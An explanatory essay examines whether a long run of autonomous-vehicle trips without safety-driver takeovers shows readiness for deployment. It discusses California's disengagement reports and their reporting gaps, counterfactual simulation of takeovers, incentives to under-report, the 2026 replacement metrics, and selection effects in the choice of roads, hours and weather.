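# Whether thousands of disengagement-free trips show that an autonomous vehicle is ready for deployment

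## The argument from long runs without intervention

In an autonomous vehicle, a computer system does all of the driving, including watching the traffic. Companies usually test these vehicles on public roads with a trained safety driver on board who watches the road and can take control immediately. They must eventually decide whether the vehicle can operate without that person. Developers, investors and journalists have often judged this by a single figure, the distance or number of trips the vehicle has completed without a human taking over.

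Suppose a company has tested its vehicles in one city and reports 5,000 consecutive trips of about five miles each. A safety driver rode on every trip and never took over. The company says the vehicle is therefore ready and that it will remove the driver.

The company is invented, but real companies are now taking the same step. On November 24, 2026, the driving-software developer Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber began testing robotaxis without safety drivers in four Silicon Valley cities. They had started supervised testing in December 2025 and hope to carry paying passengers in early 2027, according to De Boer's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*. Nuro's validation work included large-scale simulation and closed-course tests as well as supervised trips, while the invented company has only its 5,000 trips.

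### Levels, disengagements and readiness

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Only the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 matters here. *Levels of Automation*, a table from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 3 system as one that drives but needs a person available to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver but operates only within limited service areas.

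The standard that defines these levels, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by who performs the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle. At Level 3, a person performs it. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for help. SAE International adds that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. A long run of smooth trips tests the system's driving but may never have required the fallback.

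Those limited conditions are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the system is designed to drive. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A claim of readiness means little until the company specifies the domain.

A disengagement occurs when automated driving is switched off during a test because the system failed or a human judged that safety required taking over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* used nearly the same definition and extended it to test vehicles with nobody at the wheel. A safety driver taking the wheel at the end of a shift does not count as a disengagement. A disengagement-free run is a series of trips or miles with no recorded disengagements by either the human or the system.

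California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering driverless rides to the public as a service or product. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rules the state adopted in April 2026 require the maker of an ordinary passenger vehicle to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The maker must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The 5,000 trips total about 25,000 miles, half the mileage required for the first phase alone.

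Two standards of readiness are in common use. The first is the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, written for the self-driving company Waymo, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) treat readiness as a matter of risk assessment, in which the developer evaluates the risk that remains in a new deployment after all its precautions. Waymo checks twelve acceptance criteria before it deploys (Waymo, 2025). The second standard is that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver on the same kind of roads.

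A vehicle can meet one standard and fail the other. It could crash less often than human drivers overall but regularly fail to notice wheelchair users, a risk that few people would call reasonable. Both standards concern future harm, whereas a count of disengagements covers only past trips, so the company has to show that its record on those trips supports a conclusion about future harm.

### The four premises

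In conversation, people usually argue that the vehicle is ready because nobody had to take over. The full argument needs four premises.

1. If nobody took over, the vehicle made no dangerous error.
2. The trips driven in testing resemble those that the vehicle will drive after deployment.
3. There are enough trips to show that serious crashes are rare enough.
4. The deployed system will do as well as the tested one, with nobody ready to take over.

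Therefore the vehicle is ready for deployment.

In the first premise, a dangerous error is something the system does or fails to do that would cause a crash or near-crash unless somebody compensated. The argument needs this premise to connect the company's log of what the human driver did to a conclusion about how well the vehicle drove.

The second premise extends the result from the logged trips to future trips. If all 5,000 trips took place on dry weekday mornings, they are weak evidence of how the vehicle will drive on a rainy Saturday night. The third premise concerns the number of trips. Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so their absence from a sample is informative only if the sample is large enough to have contained some. The fourth premise concerns the removal of the safety driver, who was on board for all 5,000 trips but will not be there after deployment.

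If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, at least for the conditions in which the company tested. If any one is false, the clean record no longer supports the conclusion. The vehicle might still be ready, but the company would have to show it by other means.

### How the figure became public

Disengagement counts were an internal engineering measure until California made companies publish them. A 2012 state law allowed testing with a driver, and in 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules that required companies to report their disengagements every year. According to *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018), seven manufacturers filed the first reports on 1 January 2016: Bosch, Delphi, Google, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Tesla. Together they reported 2,704 disengagements.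 Bosch had 625 in 935 miles and Google had 341 in 424,331 miles, according to an article on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

No other state gave outsiders anything similar. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* described the following year's reports as a unique glimpse of how much the companies were testing, where, and what was going wrong. Journalists soon used the reports to rank the companies, though California DMV (2019) cautioned that it did not intend the reports for such comparisons or for broad conclusions about what the technology could do. By the time California dropped the requirement in April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), the figure had been the industry's public scorecard for a decade.

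Developers helped give it that role. When Google filed its first report, Chris Urmson, the head of its self-driving project, told USA Today in *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015* that the falling numbers were encouraging. A year later, in 2017, Waymo's post *Accelerating the pace of learning* opened with a chart of the decline. Safety-related disengagements dropped from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. The count fell from 341 to 124 even though the company drove 50 per cent more miles in 2016, a total of 635,868, nearly all on complex urban or suburban streets.

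Waymo called this a four-fold improvement and carefully described it as "one indication" of progress as it prepared to bring self-driving cars to more people. A falling rate shows that a system is getting better, but the post did not give a rate at which the safety driver could be removed.

Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, was less careful and used its disengagement record to support a date for deployment. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's rapid rate of improvement in the most complex testing environments was "why we're confident in our ability to safely deploy self-driving cars in 2019". The spokesperson gave as an example Cruise's disengagement rate for November 2017, which was equivalent to a drive from San Francisco to Detroit and back in dense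 traffic.

### What speaks for the argument

The evidence comes from supervised trips in real traffic, which test the vehicle's sensors, software, brakes and steering together, among pedestrians and drivers whose behavior isn't scripted. A simulator reproduces only the hazards its programmers thought to include, and a bench test of a camera leaves out the software that interprets the images.

Safety drivers also have good reason to take over early. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains that they learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable, so they often take over when nothing bad would have happened. This makes a high count hard to interpret, but it ought to make 5,000 trips without a disengagement more impressive, because drivers who take over so readily never did. Templeton calls disengagements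 a "messy" statistic, and in the same article he concludes that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability.

The figure is also easy to understand without technical training, unlike a report on sensor redundancy, which few people could judge. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of how many remote operators a robotaxi fleet would need, compares Waymo's average of 11,154 miles between disengagements with the 13,476 miles that the average American drives in a year. Anyone who drives can picture most of a year's driving with one interruption.

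Some specialists have tried to convert disengagement rates into crash rates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the best company in California in 2019 had 76 disengagements per million miles. It finds it feasible "on the face of it" to require a rate in proportion to the human crash rate, but then lists factors that distort the count. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes Waymo's current rate to be one disengagement per 60,000 miles and converts this to one potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles. For human drivers, it cites 2.1 crashes per million miles, or one about every 476,000 miles.

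The vehicle's estimated crash rate is lower than the human rate only because the conversion counts between one in 50 and one in 12 disengagements as potential crashes. If the true share were one in five, the same record would imply a potential crash every 300,000 miles, worse than the human figure. The conversion can't be applied to a run with no disengagements.

A sensible company would also narrow its claim. It would remove the driver only in the city where it had tested, at the same hours, in the same weather and with the same software. It would take trips as passengers ordered them, so that engineers could not pick the easy ones, and it would log every takeover by a rule fixed in advance. Waymo likewise ties its decisions to a particular operational design domain, though it draws on the results of all its safety methods. This narrower version of the argument is the one worth testing,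 because its second premise is much more plausible and it does not assume that a good record in one city proves competence in every other.

### Why the reverse does not follow

Critics have used the same reports to argue that the vehicles are not ready. In January 2016 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog asked how Google could propose a car without a steering wheel. He pointed out that in 15 months of tests the technology had failed and handed control to the driver 272 times, and the driver had felt compelled to intervene another 69 times. Two years later the companies testing in California reported 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles, or one every 220 miles, and Simpson told Bigelow that the technology was not ready for the roads without a human driver.

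His reasoning is logically valid. A vehicle that is ready to drive alone seldom needs a human to take over. These vehicles often did, so they were not ready. The second step is open to dispute, since some takeovers were unnecessary and some companies deliberately sought out difficult situations. Bosch, for example, said that it used its Californian cars to test difficult cases with systems it had no near-term plans to sell. But the conclusion holds where the takeovers were needed and the company meant to deploy the system it was testing.

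The company with the 5,000 trips starts from the same premise, that a ready vehicle seldom needs intervention. It then concludes that its vehicle is ready because it has not needed intervention. This inference is invalid because it treats a necessary condition (something every ready vehicle must satisfy) as a sufficient one (something only a ready vehicle could satisfy). *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment* (2018) states that a fully automated vehicle should never disengage, but that the absence of disengagements does not make a vehicle safe.

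Frequent interventions show that a driver, human or automated, is not ready to drive alone, but an absence of interventions may only mean that the driving was easy. A learner who gets through a month of quiet Sunday lessons without the instructor's help may be ready, or may never have met a lorry on a narrow bridge.

A clean run makes readiness more probable, even though it is not conclusive. How much more probable depends on how often an unready vehicle would produce the same run. A vehicle that brakes for no reason at every second junction would almost never complete 5,000 trips without intervention, so the run rules out that fault. But a vehicle that drives well in ordinary traffic and misreads a situation that comes up once in several hundred thousand trips would complete them nearly every time. By the end of a long test programme, engineers have usually repaired the common faults, and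 the ones still in doubt are rare.

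## What a disengagement records and what it misses

The argument's first premise is that if nobody took over, the vehicle made no dangerous error. To test this premise, we need to know which events companies record as disengagements and how often a dangerous error leads to one.

Under California's former definition, a disengagement occurred when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety was judged to require the test driver to take manual control immediately. In a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, the second condition covered the safety of the vehicle, its occupants and the public. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) gives the full wording.

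Both triggers left companies room for judgement. Good driving software constantly tests itself and issues warnings, most of them minor, as Templeton explains in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022). Each developer decides which warnings are serious enough for the software to return control to the driver. A developer that raised this threshold would report fewer failures even if its vehicles drove as before.

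Under the safety trigger, the driver first decided, often within a second or so, to take the wheel, and the company later decided whether safety had required it. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that each company applied its own definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left it out if nothing bad would have followed. Templeton guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to isolate the takeovers that mattered for safety, and that companies below that figure might not be.

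### Takeovers and dangerous errors

A takeover and a dangerous error can occur together, separately or not at all. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich documented several of these cases in September 2025, when they sent a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software around a 9.9-kilometre suburban route with a safety driver on board. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 disengagements in 26 rides and 236 kilometres. The researchers then used the van's logs to establish the cause of each one. Both takeovers in the table come from these tests.

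| | The safety driver takes over | Nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle makes a dangerous error | The vehicle loses track of a bus in front of it and accelerates towards it. The driver intervenes. | The vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car. The other driver brakes, and the vehicle completes its turn. |
| The vehicle makes no dangerous error | The vehicle approaches an object that it has already detected. The driver isn't sure that it will react and takes over. | The vehicle completes the route, stopping at red lights and giving way where it should. |

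The left turn in the table is invented because a disengagement log has no entry for an error that nobody interrupted. The Munich van made a similar error when it turned left in front of an oncoming car that a bus had hidden. It detected the car too late, and the safety driver intervened. If the other driver had braked first, the log might not have recorded the error.

A disengagement count is the sum of needed and cautious takeovers, while the number of dangerous errors is the sum of needed takeovers and uncaught errors. A count of zero means that no takeovers were needed, but it can't by itself establish that there were no uncaught errors, which the premise also requires. Six of the Munich rides had no disengagement. The researchers reviewed only the scenes that led up to disengagements, so their results don't show whether those six rides were free of errors.

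A log with no disengagements is stronger evidence that the vehicle made no dangerous errors if the safety driver catches most of them. Suppose a driver catches each dangerous error with probability q, independently of the others. If the vehicle makes k such errors, the chance that none leads to a takeover is (1 − q)ᵏ. Two errors would both go uncaught one time in a hundred with a driver who catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors, and one time in four with a driver who catches half.

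So a clean log is good evidence against frequent errors if the safety drivers catch nearly all of them. The company would have to show that they do, and the share of errors caught can't be calculated from a log without takeovers. The assumption that errors are independent also favors the company. If a vehicle regularly cuts in slightly too close and other motorists regularly make room, the safety driver may never see a reason to take over, and a driver whose attention has wandered will miss errors of every kind.

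Some faults don't even produce a near-crash. A vehicle may fail to detect a cyclist who happens to turn off before their paths cross. This was not a dangerous error in the sense used here, because nobody had to compensate for it, but the same fault could injure the next cyclist.

### What stays out of the count

A company can also give its vehicles a lot of human help without reporting a disengagement. Planned handovers, such as those at the end of a shift, are the least controversial case. Takeovers that the company classes as unrelated to safety are harder to check because only the company has the recordings.

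Remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a vehicle without driving it, is a larger gap in the record. In five of the Munich disengagements, a remote operator got the van moving again after it had stopped safely but could not determine how to continue. Seegert and colleagues counted these because their definition covers any unplanned manual intervention that changes how the vehicle moves. Under California's definition, a vehicle that pauses, receives advice and continues with its automated system switched on has not disengaged. The company with the 5,000 trips could therefore truthfully report no disengagements even if its remote staff had advised the vehicle on every trip.

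Cruise was one of four companies to include miles without a safety driver in the reports that California published in 2022. It had driven 6,400 such miles and reported no disengagements. Templeton considered this good, but he pointed out that a disengagement on those miles could only be a stop order from the remote operations centre or a failure notice from the software. Zero disengagements is easier to achieve without a safety driver who might take over when uneasy.

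The reports also had gaps because of their legal scope. They excluded private roads, other states, simulation and systems below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also excluded driving under deployment permits, so a company's disengagements were no longer made public once it began offering its service.

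### What companies wrote down

Khan and colleagues studied the reports that companies filed for 2022 and 2023, which described 14,778 disengagements. Human drivers initiated 89 per cent of them in 2022 and 84 per cent in 2023, an average of 86 per cent. The public count therefore mostly recorded human decisions. The researchers note that in many of these cases drivers took over as a precaution, as their employers had told them to do if they had any doubts.

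The reports rarely allow anyone to work out how many. Companies had to describe the facts behind each disengagement in their own words, but most entries repeated a stock phrase. Across 2022 and 2023, there were only 542 distinct descriptions, about 4 per cent of the total. Apple filed 73 per cent of the 2022 reports and 49 per cent of those for 2023, so its phrasing strongly affected any statistic. An earlier study by Boggs and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues summarise, began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and discarded about 147,000 from two companies, partly because those companies had described every human takeover as "operator takeover".

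The federal researchers read the distinct descriptions and sorted the disengagements by cause. Of those with a known cause, 24 per cent came from wrong predictions of what other road users would do, 21 per cent from faulty planning, 17 per cent from perception problems and another 17 per cent from hardware and software problems. Only 1 per cent had a cause outside the automated system.

These shares are less reliable than they appear. Failure to give way to another road user fell from 12 per cent of disengagements in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2023. The vehicles may have improved, but companies had also joined and left the programme, and some had changed the prompts their safety drivers used to write the descriptions.

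The team also tried automating the classification with a large language model. Given examples from 2022, the model assigned 95 per cent of the 2023 reports to the same category as the human reviewers. Agreement fell to between 74 and 78 per cent when the researchers counted each distinct description only once, so the higher figure is due in large part to the repetition of a few phrases. A better classifier would sort the reports faster, but it couldn't recover details missing from them.

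Skokan and Mareček examined whether the reports could at least measure progress. They found that reported disengagements had declined while the distance driven had grown, which is consistent with better technology. They did not conclude that the technology had improved by that much, because companies drove in different conditions and reported inconsistently. They also cite Sinha and colleagues, who studied the reports from 2014 to 2019 and cautioned that fewer disengagements do not necessarily mean greater safety.

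With access to a vehicle's logs, researchers can do better. Seegert and colleagues sorted their 30 disengagements into five levels:

- critical failures, where a crash or another serious hazard was imminent
- precautionary takeovers, where the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- takeovers that only prevented a traffic violation
- deadlocks
- false positives, where the van was driving safely and legally

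Six of the 30 disengagements were false positives. Most of the rest reflected real shortcomings, including three cases in which the software read a red light as green or off. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement, but even an error rate that small adds up quickly on the road.

The study covered a university prototype on one route, and the researchers acknowledge that a single expert's judgement of severity is partly subjective. A commercial fleet would have a very different mix of disengagements. But the study shows that a developer with full logs can separate needed takeovers from cautious ones, which readers of California's reports could seldom do.

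### Replaying a takeover without the human

Logs show what the vehicle was doing when the human took over. Engineers estimate what would have happened next by using counterfactual simulation, a computer replay with the takeover removed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes Waymo's method. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020.

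In its main example, a vehicle with another car behind it slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and resumes speed. The replay begins at the moment of takeover. Engineers give the driving software the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data, and let the software continue driving. They use the version that was running that day, because later versions may have learned from the same event. In the replay, the vehicle keeps slowing down.

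The engineers then compare the autonomous vehicle's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. In reality the operator sped up again and the car behind never slowed, so the two vehicles overlap in the replay. An overlap is only a possible collision, because a real driver would probably have reacted to the slowing vehicle. The engineers replace the recorded movement of the car behind with a model of a human driver, who notices the braking after a delay and then brakes or swerves within human limits. If the two vehicles still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and what the vehicle hit.

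Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts had also happened in reality, but less severely because the operator had intervened. The researchers expected no injury in 30 of the 47. The other 17 fell into the next severity class, where the chance of at least a minor injury is 10 per cent or more. Eight of those, three real and five simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. None reached the two highest classes. The most severe was a simulated crash in which another car turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path.

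Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by somebody else. In four simulated contacts, for example, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo vehicle was signalling and slowing for a right turn. Even so, the operators' takeovers prevented or softened 29 contacts that the software would not have avoided as well alone. This doesn't show that the software drives worse than an ordinary motorist, because Waymo chose its operators for their good driving records and trained them to do nothing except watch and be ready to take over. The paper therefore warns against treating their performance as typical of human drivers.

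The same results show how much a disengagement rate depends on the reporting rule. The paper counts any switching-off of automated driving as a disengagement, and finds that more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. If that share applies to the 6.1 million miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements. The rate would then be at least one every 210 miles if all of them were reported, but one every 210,000 miles if only those followed by contact in simulation were. California's definition lay between these extremes, and each company decided which disengagements met it.

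Counterfactual simulation requires assumptions about how other people would have behaved. Waymo's models produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in reaction time and attention. In one case, a car was approaching at night on the wrong side of the road. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved. If Waymo had modeled an alert driver, the simulated cars might not have crashed. Similarly, some of the replays that ended without contact would have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. The paper describes the method as informative but not definitive, and suggests that a future version could give each outcome a probability.

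Replaying takeovers in simulation can separate needed ones from cautious ones. Its main limitation for the first premise is that every replay starts with a takeover, so it can't find errors that didn't lead to a takeover. A company with 5,000 disengagement-free trips therefore can't use this method to look for errors in those trips.

### Pressure on the safety driver

Safety drivers normally take over at the slightest unease. A run without takeovers is impressive only if they keep doing so when their employer wants no takeovers.

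Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous-vehicle safety, argues in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* that counting disengagements penalises any company that tells its drivers to be extra quick to intervene. If the next round of funding may depend on the count, managers and drivers come under pressure to let borderline situations continue. He gives the hypothetical example of a test vehicle that runs a red light late at night. The safety driver sees no cross traffic, knows that the company wants good numbers and lets the vehicle go. The log shows no disengagement, even though the vehicle made an obvious mistake.

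Koopman is equally worried about how companies filter disengagements afterward. If a company reports only takeovers where simulation shows that the vehicle would have hit something, it leaves out those where the vehicle would have missed a pedestrian by ten feet, which seems reasonable, but also those where it would have missed by an inch. He doesn't accuse any company of deliberately manipulating its figures, and neither example is a documented case. His claim is about incentives, and it is plausible because the driver, the manager and the analyst all benefit from reporting fewer disengagements.

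A driver who waits longer to take over moves some events from the table's takeover column to its no-takeover column. This does no harm if the takeover would only have been cautious, but if it was needed, the driver is relying on luck or on another road user. Waiting longer also lowers the share of errors that drivers catch. In the earlier calculation, a fall in that share from 90 per cent to 50 per cent made it 25 times as likely that two errors would both go uncaught.

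The company reported no cautious takeovers in 25,000 miles. The vehicle may have driven so smoothly that its drivers never felt uneasy, but the drivers may also have learned to wait before taking over, or the company may have removed cautious takeovers from the log. The total fits all three explanations. The company could settle the matter by publishing its instructions to drivers, its reporting rule and the raw log.

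Developers have made similar complaints. Kyle Vogt, a Cruise co-founder who was then its chief technology officer, criticized the measure sharply in a 2020 post, two years after a spokesperson had cited Cruise's disengagement rate as a reason for confidence in a 2019 deployment. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or in situations that the vehicle could have handled. He compared this to sitting in the back of a car and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. He also accused companies of choosing easy demonstration routes to keep their counts low, and rejected the idea that thousands of such trips "without a human touching the wheel" are the ultimate sign of readiness.

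Vogt had an interest in the matter because his company, Cruise, had to publish the figures. He promised that Cruise would release a statistically sound comparison with human drivers once its vehicles were ready for deployment. His examples mainly concern counts that are too high, so they would not by themselves discredit a count of zero. Koopman's objection weakens the argument from disengagement-free trips more, because it explains how a count can be too low.

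Templeton proposed keeping disengagements but sorting them by what would have happened otherwise. The first group is dangerous actions that lead to contact in simulation, graded by severity. The second is dangerous actions that would have broken a traffic rule without contact, and the third is software faults that would have had either result. Two more groups cover excessive caution, depending on whether it blocks traffic, and another covers cases where the vehicle declines to do something it can't do. The last two are the safety driver's misplaced worries and routine events such as breaks.

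Under this scheme, a company could tell its drivers to intervene whenever they liked, since unnecessary takeovers would be classed as harmless. This would remove much of the pressure on drivers to wait before taking over. But each company would sort takeovers using its own simulator, and Templeton concedes that without audits it would be hard to ensure that companies all measured the same way.

The usual reply to these critics is that an imperfect public measure is better than none. Even Koopman grants that developers work in great secrecy and that disengagements were really the only measure of progress available to outsiders. The reports also made it hard for a company whose cars needed a human to take over every few miles to present itself as ready, and Templeton was willing to class companies with very low mileage per disengagement as immature.

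The reply works for poor records, which are hard to explain away entirely, but it gives little support to treating excellent records as proof of readiness. It also assumes that publishing the figure does no harm. Koopman thinks publication may make road tests more dangerous. He wants regulators to stop demanding the figure and to ask instead for measures of how safely companies conduct their tests, such as crashes. He thinks a transport department's job is to protect people on the road, not to measure the industry's progress. If he is right about the pressure on drivers, publishing the figure put the public at greater risk, though nobody has measured how much greater.

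### What California collects instead

Companies told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that disengagements were no longer a meaningful measure of safety and that they relied on more direct ones, such as crash rates compared with those of human drivers. The DMV eventually agreed in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it added that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

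After more than a decade of reports, the regulator's final statement described the old rule as requiring companies to count any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's own definition was narrower.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that replaced the disengagement report with several measures. The table lists these measures as the DMV set them out two months earlier, in February.

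| Measure | What a company has to report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Failures that stop the automated system from driving reliably, during testing with a safety driver and during deployment |
| Immobilizations | Cases in which a driverless vehicle becomes immobilized, during testing or deployment; the list sets no numerical threshold |
| Hard braking | Braking during testing that slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher |
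| Crashes | Crashes covered by the June 2025 version of the federal reporting order |
| Police notices | Every notice that an officer issues for a traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle |
| Distance | All miles driven in testing and deployment |

The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. During testing, it applies when a driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation, so interventions made out of caution no longer add to a public total. This addresses part of Koopman's objection. But the company still decides whether the system malfunctioned, and the same kind of discretion made the old count hard to interpret.

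Under that decision, most needed takeovers might go unreported if companies read "malfunction" narrowly. When the Munich van failed to anticipate the car behind the bus, its software worked as built but was not good enough. Khan and colleagues cite a study of the 2021 reports that attributed 69 per cent of disengagements to such insufficiencies and only 14 per cent to faults. A broader reading is possible, because the causes that the California DMV planned to list on the form include the actions of other road users, the weather and construction work. How many takeovers are reported will depend largely on how the department enforces the term.

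A computer can detect each braking event from the vehicle's speed, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The planned report also includes the object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. An analyst could use these to tell a late reaction from an early one. If an obstacle is 20 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the vehicle has two seconds left. The report could reveal an error that the vehicle corrected at the last moment without a takeover, which the old count would have missed.

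But hard braking is often the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. A company that wanted a lower figure could tune its software to brake just below the threshold, which might be less safe. The DMV also restricted the measure to faster roads after companies warned that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public, so hard braking on a 25 mph residential street goes unreported. The measure applies only in autonomous mode, so it also excludes braking by a safety driver who has taken over.

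Crashes and police notices are harder to dispute than takeovers, but a crash report comes after the harm, and a notice requires an officer to learn of the violation. Immobilization reports cover vehicles that get stuck, which can affect traffic and emergency services. These reports continue after deployment, when disengagement reports used to stop. None of these measures would reliably record the left turn in which the other driver braked, because the autonomous vehicle didn't brake hard, break down or hit anything, and probably no officer was watching.

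The change also makes a record of trips without takeovers harder to verify. Under the old rule, a company that claimed 5,000 such trips had to file a report that journalists could compare with the claim, even if the company had chosen what to include. Now it has to report only the takeovers it attributes to a system failure, and it keeps the full log.

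## How the choice of roads, conditions and trips shapes the record

The argument's second premise is that test trips resemble the trips the vehicle will make after deployment. Koopman contrasts a vehicle that laps a deserted block at four in the morning under a clear sky with one that tries to cross all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges during a blizzard. A mile of either adds the same amount to a company's total. The vehicle on the block would almost certainly go longer without a disengagement, but its engineers would learn very little from it.

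Exposure is how much driving a vehicle did in each kind of condition, usually measured in miles. If the company with the 5,000 trips drove 24,000 of its 25,000 miles in daylight, its vehicles had little exposure to darkness. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way someone chose the trips is related to how hard they were or how well they went. A company can cause one after testing by publishing only its best run, or beforehand through ordinary decisions about where, when and how its vehicles drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, warned in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a vehicle tested in light traffic could accumulate miles without disengagements and still be unsafe in congestion.

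### How a hard trip drops out of the record

Suppose somebody in the company's test city wants to go from a downtown restaurant to the airport at eleven on a rainy Saturday night. Several decisions, most made long before that evening, determine whether this trip enters the record.

The company decides in advance which streets its vehicles may use. According to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood where human drivers crash less often than in other parts of the city. Waymo's first driverless fleet in Arizona covered 909,000 miles and carried passengers only in the suburb of Chandler. Limits on speed and road type also shape the record. In June 2024, Waymo's service covered nearly all ordinary streets with speed limits up to 50 mph, but freeways made up very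 little of its driverless mileage.

Outsiders can detect a company's choice of roads fairly easily, because the company has to tell its customers where they can ride. They can compare the service map with public crash records to see whether human drivers crash less inside the area than outside it. But the map doesn't show how many miles the vehicles drove on each street. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) notes that US operators don't have to report this, although at least one has routinely published its mileage.

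Even if the service area includes downtown, trips there may be excluded at some hours. In 2023 Cruise said it ran 100 cars in San Francisco during the day and 300 at night, according to Wolf Street's *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco* (2023). Such a fleet has an easier task than one that works mainly by day in that it meets fewer delivery vans and school crossings per mile, but a harder one in that it meets more drunk drivers. Anyone can count the vehicles on a street at different hours, but measuring how those hours affect the record requires the company's mileage for each hour.

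According to Chen and colleagues, Waymo's vehicles drove in rain and fog but stopped operating when heavy rain, heavy fog or blowing sand passed certain thresholds. Such weather was uncommon in the places where Waymo then operated. Suspending service in a storm is prudent, but it means the record includes no trips in those conditions. An outsider who has the times of all trips could compare them with weather-station data. Without those times, an outsider could try to book rides whenever a storm arrives. If the log contains no trips from the wettest hours of the year, the company hasn't tested its vehicles in heavy rain.

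The airport may be off limits too. Waymo's early service in the Phoenix suburbs did not go there, although airport trips are one of the few reasons a suburban resident might hail a taxi. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* suggests that the chaotic passenger drop-off area may have been too difficult for the software. In the post that Jalopnik quoted, Vogt accused companies more generally of restricting pick-up and drop-off points to keep disengagements down. A refused request adds no miles, so it can't be detected from a company's mileage. Test riders can request trips to airports, stadiums and hospitals and note the refusals. They should also note where the vehicle lets them out, because it may avoid a crowded kerb by stopping around the corner.

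Even after the company's app accepts a trip, the route planner can avoid the hard parts, for instance by making three right turns instead of one left turn across oncoming traffic. Vogt said that companies limited which manoeuvres their vehicles attempted. He was talking about competitors and names no company in the passage, so this is an allegation, not a finding. A rider can easily check for such avoidance by comparing the vehicle's route with the quickest one that a navigation app offers at the same moment. One detour means little, since human drivers also avoid bad junctions, but a vehicle that never makes a particular left turn in hundreds of trips is probably avoiding it.

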